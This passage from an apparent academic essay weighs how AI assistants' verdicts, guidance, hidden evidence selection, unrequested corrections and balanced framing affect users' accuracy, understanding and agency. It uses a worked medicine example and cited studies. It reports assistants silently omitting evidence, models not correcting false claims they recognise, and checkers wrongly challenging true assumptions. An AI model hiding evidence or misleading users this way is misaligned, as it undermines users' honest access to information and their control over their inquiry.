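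Trattner illustrates the difficulties with a study of health claims that doesn't fully follow the protocol either. The study randomly assigned 552 American adults to see the AI's verdict first, to see the evidence first, or to practise with sources, and 474 returned about eight days later to judge new claims. The evidence-first group did no better than the verdict-first group, and the estimate slightly favoured the verdict-first group. In the earlier session, the verdict-first group got 89% right with the AI and 69% without it. But they always had the AI for the first four claims and worked without it on the last four, so tiredness or practice could account for some of the gap.

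### What the outcomes measure

The outcomes in these experiments correspond only loosely to the measures that philosophers argue about.

| Outcome | Examples | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers while the assistant is available | The 21-point gain in Rani and colleagues; practice scores in mathematics | True belief at the time |
| Belief about the same claim later | Costello and colleagues; repeated claims in *Althea* | Whether a true belief lasts |
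| Correct answers to new problems without help | Liu and colleagues; Shen and Tamkin; new claims in *Althea* | Understanding, by proxy |
| Skipping problems, or working alone before asking for help | Liu and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | Epistemic agency, very indirectly |

Unassisted scores are a reasonable but far from perfect proxy for understanding. Someone who understands a subject should be able to handle new cases. But a person can add fractions by a memorised procedure without knowing why it works, and a person who does know why may skip the problem because their score has no consequences. Shen and Tamkin's quiz comes closest to testing the abilities Hills describes, since developers had to explain concepts, work out what code does and find out why it fails. A veritist also has reason to care about unassisted scores, because they help to predict how many true beliefs people will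 form without an assistant. This leaves open how much such predictions matter if help is always available.

There is therefore fairly strong evidence that accuracy and understanding diverge, at least when accuracy means accuracy with help. There is much less evidence about agency. Someone who skips a problem might have stopped directing her inquiry, or she might have sensibly decided that the problem isn't worth her time. Rani and colleagues measured independent thinking by counting phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" in people's messages, but these could easily reflect how someone writes. *Althea* rates its conditions as high, moderate or low in authorship, meaning how far the user is the source of the judgement, but the researchers based those ratings on the design of each condition and didn't measure authorship in the participants. HumanAgencyBench scores only the replies of assistants.

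Asking people whether they feel in control may not help much in measuring independent judgement. Trattner describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar with a misleading AI assistant, in which some versions of the interface gave people ways to verify its answers. Taking steps to verify the answers made people trust the assistant less, as it should have, but the researchers detected no difference in people's sense of agency.

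The deeper problem is that researchers chose the questions in nearly all of these experiments, and choosing questions is a central part of epistemic agency. One participant in the *Althea* experiment tried to pursue a question of her own, which the accuracy score did not count. While checking a claim about Barack Obama and Jeffrey Epstein, she wanted to find out who owned a trust mentioned in the claim, but the system "directed [her] back to the original question".

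## Which filtering and steering serves the user under each measure?

If an assistant makes people more accurate now but weakens their unassisted judgement, whether it serves them depends partly on how often they will have to manage without it.

Nadia has ten questions about medicines to answer today, and she will face *n* similar questions later without help. On her own, she would get six right today and 60% right later. If an assistant gives her only the answers, she gets nine right today but only 50% later, because she has had less practice. If it guides her through the evidence and leaves the conclusions to her, she gets seven right today and 70% later.

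| Policy | Right today | Right later | Total if *n* = 0 | Total if *n* = 10 | Total if *n* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 6 | 60% | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Verdicts | 9 | 50% | 9 | 14 | 29 |
| Guidance | 7 | 70% | 7 | 14 | 35 |

Verdicts give Nadia a total of 9 + 0.5*n* right answers, and guidance gives her 7 + 0.7*n*. The totals are equal when *n* is 10. When *n* is larger, even someone who cares only about true beliefs should want the assistant to guide her instead of telling her the answers. When *n* is above 30, she would do better with no assistant than with verdicts. Nadia answers every question, so each extra right answer also means one fewer wrong answer, and these comparisons hold however errors are weighed against truths.

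The number *n* counts only the later questions she faces alone. Suppose the assistant also helps with some later questions, as well as it does today. Verdicts then gain her 0.2 of a right answer on each question with help, and guidance gains her the same amount on each question without it, so guidance leads to more true beliefs only if she faces more than half of all her questions alone. That may be true of a medical student, but it is much less likely for someone who only wants to understand her own prescriptions and always has her phone.

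If reliable help is always available, *n* is zero, and Nadia gets nine right answers with verdicts and seven with guidance. Anyone who still prefers guidance has to value understanding or agency for something other than the right answers they lead to. Pritchard can say that understanding is part of a good life whether or not Nadia ever needs it. But he would also have to say that it is worth two more wrong answers about medicines, which is hard to accept if she is about to take them.

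### Error rates and urgent questions

The break-even point depends on the assistant's accuracy. If its verdicts are always right, guidance is better only when there are more than 15 later questions. If they are right 80% of the time, it takes more than five, and if they are right 70% of the time, even one later question is enough. These figures assume that Nadia does equally well with guidance however accurate the assistant is. But an assistant that often gets answers wrong will probably choose and explain evidence badly too. If guidance loses half as many right answers as verdicts do, the break-even point at 80% accuracy is 7.5 later questions instead of 5.

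The example also assumes that Nadia believes every verdict. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. If Nadia checked the verdicts that seemed odd, she would catch some errors and get some practice, so verdicts might leave her better off than the table suggests.

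Urgency has the opposite effect from error. If a right answer today matters *w* times as much as a right answer later, the break-even point rises from 10 later questions to 10*w*. Nadia might need to know within minutes whether two medicines are safe together. If she gave today's answers five times the weight of later ones, guidance would do better only if she had more than 50 later questions. A veritist who weights truths by how much they interest the person can count urgency. Ahlstrom would call it a practical reason for wanting the verdict that doesn't change which policy is epistemically better.

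Usually only one or two of the ten questions will be urgent. The assistant could give a verdict on the medicines she is about to take and guide her through the other nine questions. She would then get about 7.2 right answers today and most of the practice. A developer who must choose one style for every question faces a much harder trade-off than an assistant that can tell which questions are urgent.

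### A hidden selection of evidence

Under a fourth policy, the assistant silently leaves out studies that readers tend to overrate, and Nadia believes she has seen a fair sample. Her results are the same as under guidance, with seven right today and 70% later, and she understands the medicines equally well. Neither counting true beliefs nor measuring understanding gives a reason to prefer open guidance to this policy. Anyone who prefers open guidance must therefore care about epistemic agency or honesty.

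The case of the historian whose librarian secretly removed books suggested that the complaint might be moral rather than epistemic. Whatever kind of value agency has, Nadia's case lets us measure how much it matters to someone. If open guidance and hidden selection work equally well, even a slight preference for agency is enough to make someone choose open guidance. We can then ask whether they would still choose it if Nadia got only six questions right today, or five. The largest loss they would accept shows how much weight they give to agency.

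Open guidance also leaves studies out, since nobody could read every study of every medicine. The fourth policy is worse for agency because Nadia can't do anything about the selection. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) argues that epistemic agency requires that a person can understand the limits of what she has delegated and intervene effectively when she reaches them, though she needn't manually control every operation. A formal right to approve or reject what the machine proposes is not enough. Nadia keeps that right under the fourth policy, because she can still refuse to believe the conclusion, but she has no reason to ask for the missing studies because she doesn't know any are missing. Telling her that the assistant had left out four small trials, and offering to show them, would solve most of the problem.

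It would also be difficult to keep the results equal in practice. If the assistant leaves out a good study by mistake, a reader who knows about the omission may ask to see it, but one who doesn't know will be misled. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes another problem, using a formal model of how people's values change. The model includes a number between 0 and 1 for how far an assistant stands between a person and the world. As this number rises, people learn more slowly from the world and the assistant influences them more. As it approaches 1, their direct feedback disappears. The model concerns values, not beliefs about medicines, but the same thing could easily happen with beliefs, in which case Nadia's 70% would fall over time.

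### Six kinds of filtering and steering

Assistants influence what people believe in many ways besides giving verdicts and guidance. The table compares six of them.

| Behaviour | True belief | Justification | Understanding | Epistemic agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources by reliability | Good if the ranking is accurate | Good if she has reason to trust the ranking | Little effect | Good if she can see and change its basis |
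| Omitting true but misleading evidence | Good if it prevents more errors than it causes | Doubtful, because her grounds are one-sided | Usually bad | Bad unless she agreed to it |
| A false but useful simplification | Bad unless it leads to enough further truths | Bad for the false belief itself | Often good | Bad if she can't tell it is one |
| Unrequested correction | Good if the assistant seldom "corrects" truths | Good if it gives reasons | Good if it explains the mistake | Good unless she has asked for no comments |
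| Answering with a question | Often bad today, perhaps good later | Good if it leads her to better grounds | Good | Depends on whether she wants it |
| Presenting both sides equally when one is far better supported | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad, although it looks good |

Ranking is the least controversial because it removes nothing. Suppose four of ten articles about a drug are sound and Nadia reads only the first two. In a random order, both will be sound about 13% of the time, but with an accurate ranking they always will be. But an inaccurate ranking can be worse than a random one, because people take a high position as a sign of quality. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, list ranking and popularity among the signals that shape whom people believe online. They also point out that people can discount unreliable testimony only if they keep track of where it came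 from. An assistant that merges ten articles into one paragraph makes this much harder, even if it weighs them perfectly.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests visually distinguishing claims based on a peer-reviewed consensus from those an assistant has pieced together from blogs. It also warns about personalised assistants that give each user only the most efficient path to an answer, because people make unexpected discoveries on less efficient ones. Ranking is safer than filtering for such discoveries, since a user can still scroll down to an unusual article in tenth place.

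A false but useful simplification, such as the one about the air in the driver's tyres, generally serves the user better if the assistant says it is simplifying. Nadia can then ask for the full account when she wants it.

#### Corrections that nobody asked for

Correcting a false claim that a user makes in passing seems good by every measure. Sturgeon and colleagues count such corrections as support for agency, because a misinformed person may act against her own goals. In their tests, most models typically neither mentioned nor repeated the false claim, so a real user would probably have kept the false belief.

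But an assistant that corrects more falsehoods may also wrongly reject more truths. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 questions that people had put to a chatbot and judged that only about 13 rested on a false assumption. They then tested methods for catching such assumptions, and the methods that caught more false ones tended to reject more true ones. With web search, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of the false assumptions in one set of factual questions, but also 24% of the true ones.

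If 100 questions each rested on one assumption, and 13 of those assumptions were false, a checker with those rates would correct about 12 false assumptions and wrongly challenge about 21 true ones. On a set of questions about cancer, the same model rejected 96% of false assumptions and 69% of true ones. At those rates, it would still correct about 12 false assumptions but wrongly challenge about 60 true ones. Wang and colleagues scored replies to questions with true and false assumptions, weighted the scores by how common each kind was, and found that answering directly, with no special check, did best.

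That score treats every question as equally important. A veritist could reply that correcting a false belief about chemotherapy matters more than avoiding casting doubt on a true one. For that reply to work in the cancer example, each right correction would have to be worth nearly five wrong challenges. Wang and colleagues also note that false assumptions may be more common in medicine and law than in ordinary conversation. Right corrections would outnumber wrong challenges in the cancer example only if more than about 42% of the assumptions were false. Newer models may have better rates, but even a low rate of wrong challenges will still matter, because true assumptions are so much more common than false ones.

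Models can also fail to correct claims that they recognise as false. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they were presented alone but only 10% inside a task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68% respectively. In one small model, Chen and colleagues found similar internal signs of surprise at the false claims in both conditions, so the task seems to have suppressed the correction but not the knowledge.

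But the tasks included instructions that discouraged unrequested comments, so the models were partly following instructions. Someone who values epistemic agency could defend the models, at least when the false claim makes little difference to the task. The usual remedy is to do the task and add one sentence correcting the claim, which takes the user a few seconds to read and leaves her free to ignore it. This works less well if the assistant adds a correction to every reply and is often wrong, because she will soon stop reading them.

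#### Questions instead of answers

An assistant may ask the user a question because it needs the answer or because answering would benefit her. If Nadia asks how much paracetamol a child can take, the assistant should ask how much the child weighs. This makes a correct answer more likely, and it serves the other measures too. Sturgeon and colleagues deduct four points out of ten from a reply whose questions overlook the most important missing information. They also accept that an experienced user may know her request is ambiguous and still prefer the best immediate answer.

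A guiding question, such as "What do you think happens to the drug in the liver?", makes Nadia do some of the work herself. Pritchard usually recommends this approach to parents, although he thinks simply telling a child the truth is sometimes better. But Nadia isn't a child, and asking her a guiding question she didn't want withholds the answer from her. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* gives an example of a guiding question that the assistant asks only "if the user so wishes". That condition lets the question serve her agency as well as her understanding. An unwanted question overrules the direction she chose for her inquiry, even though it improves her ability to direct it.

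#### Two sides with unequal support

Giving both sides of a question equal space is a form of emphasis, even when it is meant to respect the user's judgement. It therefore doesn't clearly follow from OpenAI's instruction that its models avoid steering users with an agenda. If the evidence makes a claim 95% likely and a balanced summary leaves Nadia undecided, her expected Brier score is 0.25, worse than the roughly 0.05 she would get by believing the claim to the degree that the evidence supports.

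The summary doesn't help her decide for herself either, because it gives her a false impression of the evidence she has to weigh. A fair summary would describe both sides and how well the evidence supports each. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* recommends that assistants explain why a debate exists and recognise when scientists have reached a firm consensus despite a vocal fringe. Giving the reasons for the minority view may also help her understand why most scientists reject it. The assistant's tone can still undo some of this benefit. *Beyond Epistemia* points out that a measured, authoritative style can make people rely on an answer more even when its content is the same, and suggests formats that visibly separate evidence, inference and uncertainty.

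### Protecting one belief at the expense of others

The measures disagree most about leaving out true but misleading evidence. In Pritchard's case, hiding some feature of a person's surroundings protects her true beliefs but blocks her understanding. A paternalist who aims only at true belief would presumably hide the feature, while one who values understanding as part of a good life would presumably reveal it, even if the person ended up with fewer true beliefs.

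How often the two would disagree depends on what people do with the evidence. Suppose a user has ten true beliefs about the drug that showed no benefit in the trial because patients took it too late. If she reads about the trial and works out what went wrong, she keeps all ten and gains four. If it only confuses her, she loses three. With these invented numbers, even someone who counts only true beliefs should tell her about the trial if her chance of working it out is above 3/7 (about 43%).

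If her chance of understanding why timing matters is below 43%, the measures of true belief and understanding conflict. At 30%, for instance, telling her about the evidence gives her that chance of understanding but leaves her with 0.9 fewer true beliefs on average. The assistant can raise her chance by mentioning when the patients took the drug, which will probably let most readers see the point. The conflict then remains only for evidence that no reasonably short explanation would put in context, or for readers who would skip the explanation.

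Counting only beliefs about the drug also understates the harm of leaving the trial out. Evidence can also affect beliefs about other things when it combines with further evidence in ways that an outsider doesn't foresee. Joshi calls these effects epistemic spillovers and illustrates them with a murder mystery. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green. He worries that Peacock will make too much of the fact that Scarlett was seen leaving the house that evening, so he doesn't mention it, and Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it. But Peacock also knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If Mustard had told her about the sighting, she would have realized that Scarlett was involved in Wadsworth's insurance fraud.

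To avoid this, an interferer has to know what the other person already knows, as well as the truth about the question. Spillovers could be beneficial, since the missing evidence might also have misled Peacock about something else. Joshi replies that people are fairly good at seeing what most evidence supports, so losing some of it will do more harm than good on average. This is plausible for everyday evidence such as wet streets, but less so for medical statistics.

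Another difficulty is that evidence rarely bears on only one field. A finding about a drug may affect how far to trust its manufacturer, or whether a public health programme is worth its cost. Judging those effects is outside a drug expert's expertise, and she may be unable to do it. Joshi thinks this leaves room for interference only in narrow settings, such as a mathematics lesson, or where the other effects matter little, as in a trial.

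An AI assistant has an advantage over Mustard, because it knows something about nearly every field and may remember months of conversation with the user. But it doesn't know most of what she has seen and heard elsewhere, and a rule that its developers adopt will affect all its users. Suppose a rule to leave out the trial stops 200 of every 1,000 users from forming a false belief about the drug, but also stops 50 of them from reaching the truth on each of five other questions. The rule then prevents 200 false beliefs and 250 true ones. The developers could detect the first effect by testing what users believed about the drug, but they would probably miss the second because they wouldn't know which five questions to test.

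Joshi recommends looking for less blunt tools than hiding misleading evidence. In one that the philosopher Endre Begby has discussed, the expert mentions the evidence and says that researchers have already taken it into account. For the drug, the assistant would include the trial and say that later studies allowed for the late doses. The user then has the evidence in case it bears on something else. She may still give it too much weight, so this is not always as effective as hiding it, but the assistant is much less likely to mislead her about matters that nobody considered.

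### Ways of combining the measures

A developer who thinks more than one measure matters can combine them most directly by giving each a weight and adding up the results. If Nadia will always have help, verdicts lead by two right answers and guidance leads by 20 percentage points of unassisted accuracy. Guidance comes out ahead if the 20 points are worth more than the two right answers. But the example doesn't establish their relative worth, and agency has no agreed unit.

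Using weights also makes it easy to count the same thing twice. When Nadia answers 40 questions alone, her better accuracy already adds eight right answers to her total, so adding a bonus for understanding is reasonable only if understanding is worth something beyond those answers. Bullock's dilemma applies to weights too. If they reflect what each good contributes to Nadia's well-being, her peace of mind should also have a weight. If they reflect purely epistemic value, the philosophers who disagree about that value will disagree about the weights.

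Setting a minimum for each measure avoids having to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. A developer might require at least seven right answers today and at least 60% accuracy later, which rules out verdicts and having no assistant but allows guidance. Raising the first minimum to eight rules out all the policies. An assistant also gets no credit for improvements above a minimum, so raising Nadia's later accuracy from 60% to 90% counts for nothing, while letting it fall to 59% disqualifies the assistant. Minimums are most useful where one kind of failure is especially bad, such as a wrong answer about a dangerous combination of medicines. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* proposes a similar minimum to protect society's interests. Every assistant would refuse certain things, such as content that clearly and immediately endangers public health. Otherwise, it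 would add context by default and leave control with the user.

Another rule allows a change only if it causes no loss on any measure. This extends Ahlstrom's requirement to understanding and agency, and his alignment condition similarly avoids weighing one thing against another. The rule works well for small improvements, such as telling Nadia which studies the assistant left out, if this doesn't lower her accuracy. For larger changes, the result depends on the starting point. Compared with having no assistant, guidance passes because she does better both today and later, while verdicts fail because her later accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. Once the assistant is in use, the rule keeps in place whichever of these two policies the developer happened to adopt first, because a switch from verdicts to guidance would give her two fewer right answers today, and a switch from guidance to verdicts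 would make her do worse later.

The last option is to let users choose. Nadia knows better than any developer whether she is studying for an exam or needs an answer before the pharmacy closes, and in the example those facts largely determine which policy gives her more true beliefs. She also knows how much she cares about understanding medicines. An assistant could give her a verdict with the evidence one click away. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that users should be able to open the evidence behind a claim when they want to. Long explanations she didn't ask for can backfire, since people may ignore them or trust an answer more just because it comes with an explanation.

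However, the overconfidence that Ahlstrom-Vij describes would lead some users to choose verdicts because they wrongly expect to do just as well later without help. Before they decide, the assistant could tell them how others have done or offer an occasional unassisted test. The rule also puts Nadia's right to direct her inquiry ahead of the other two measures, because it lets her choose verdicts that will leave her with fewer true beliefs and less understanding.

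Asking her to choose before every answer would also be tiresome, so the assistant needs a default or has to guess. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec has a new subsection on context, which, according to Newsroom America, explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want. A guess from past conversations will often be right, but the assistant may mistake a habit for a preference. Someone who has asked for quick verdicts all year might want guidance now that her exam is a month away. Nadia also can't choose between open guidance and a hidden selection of evidence, because she would have to be told about the selection, and then it would no longer be hidden.
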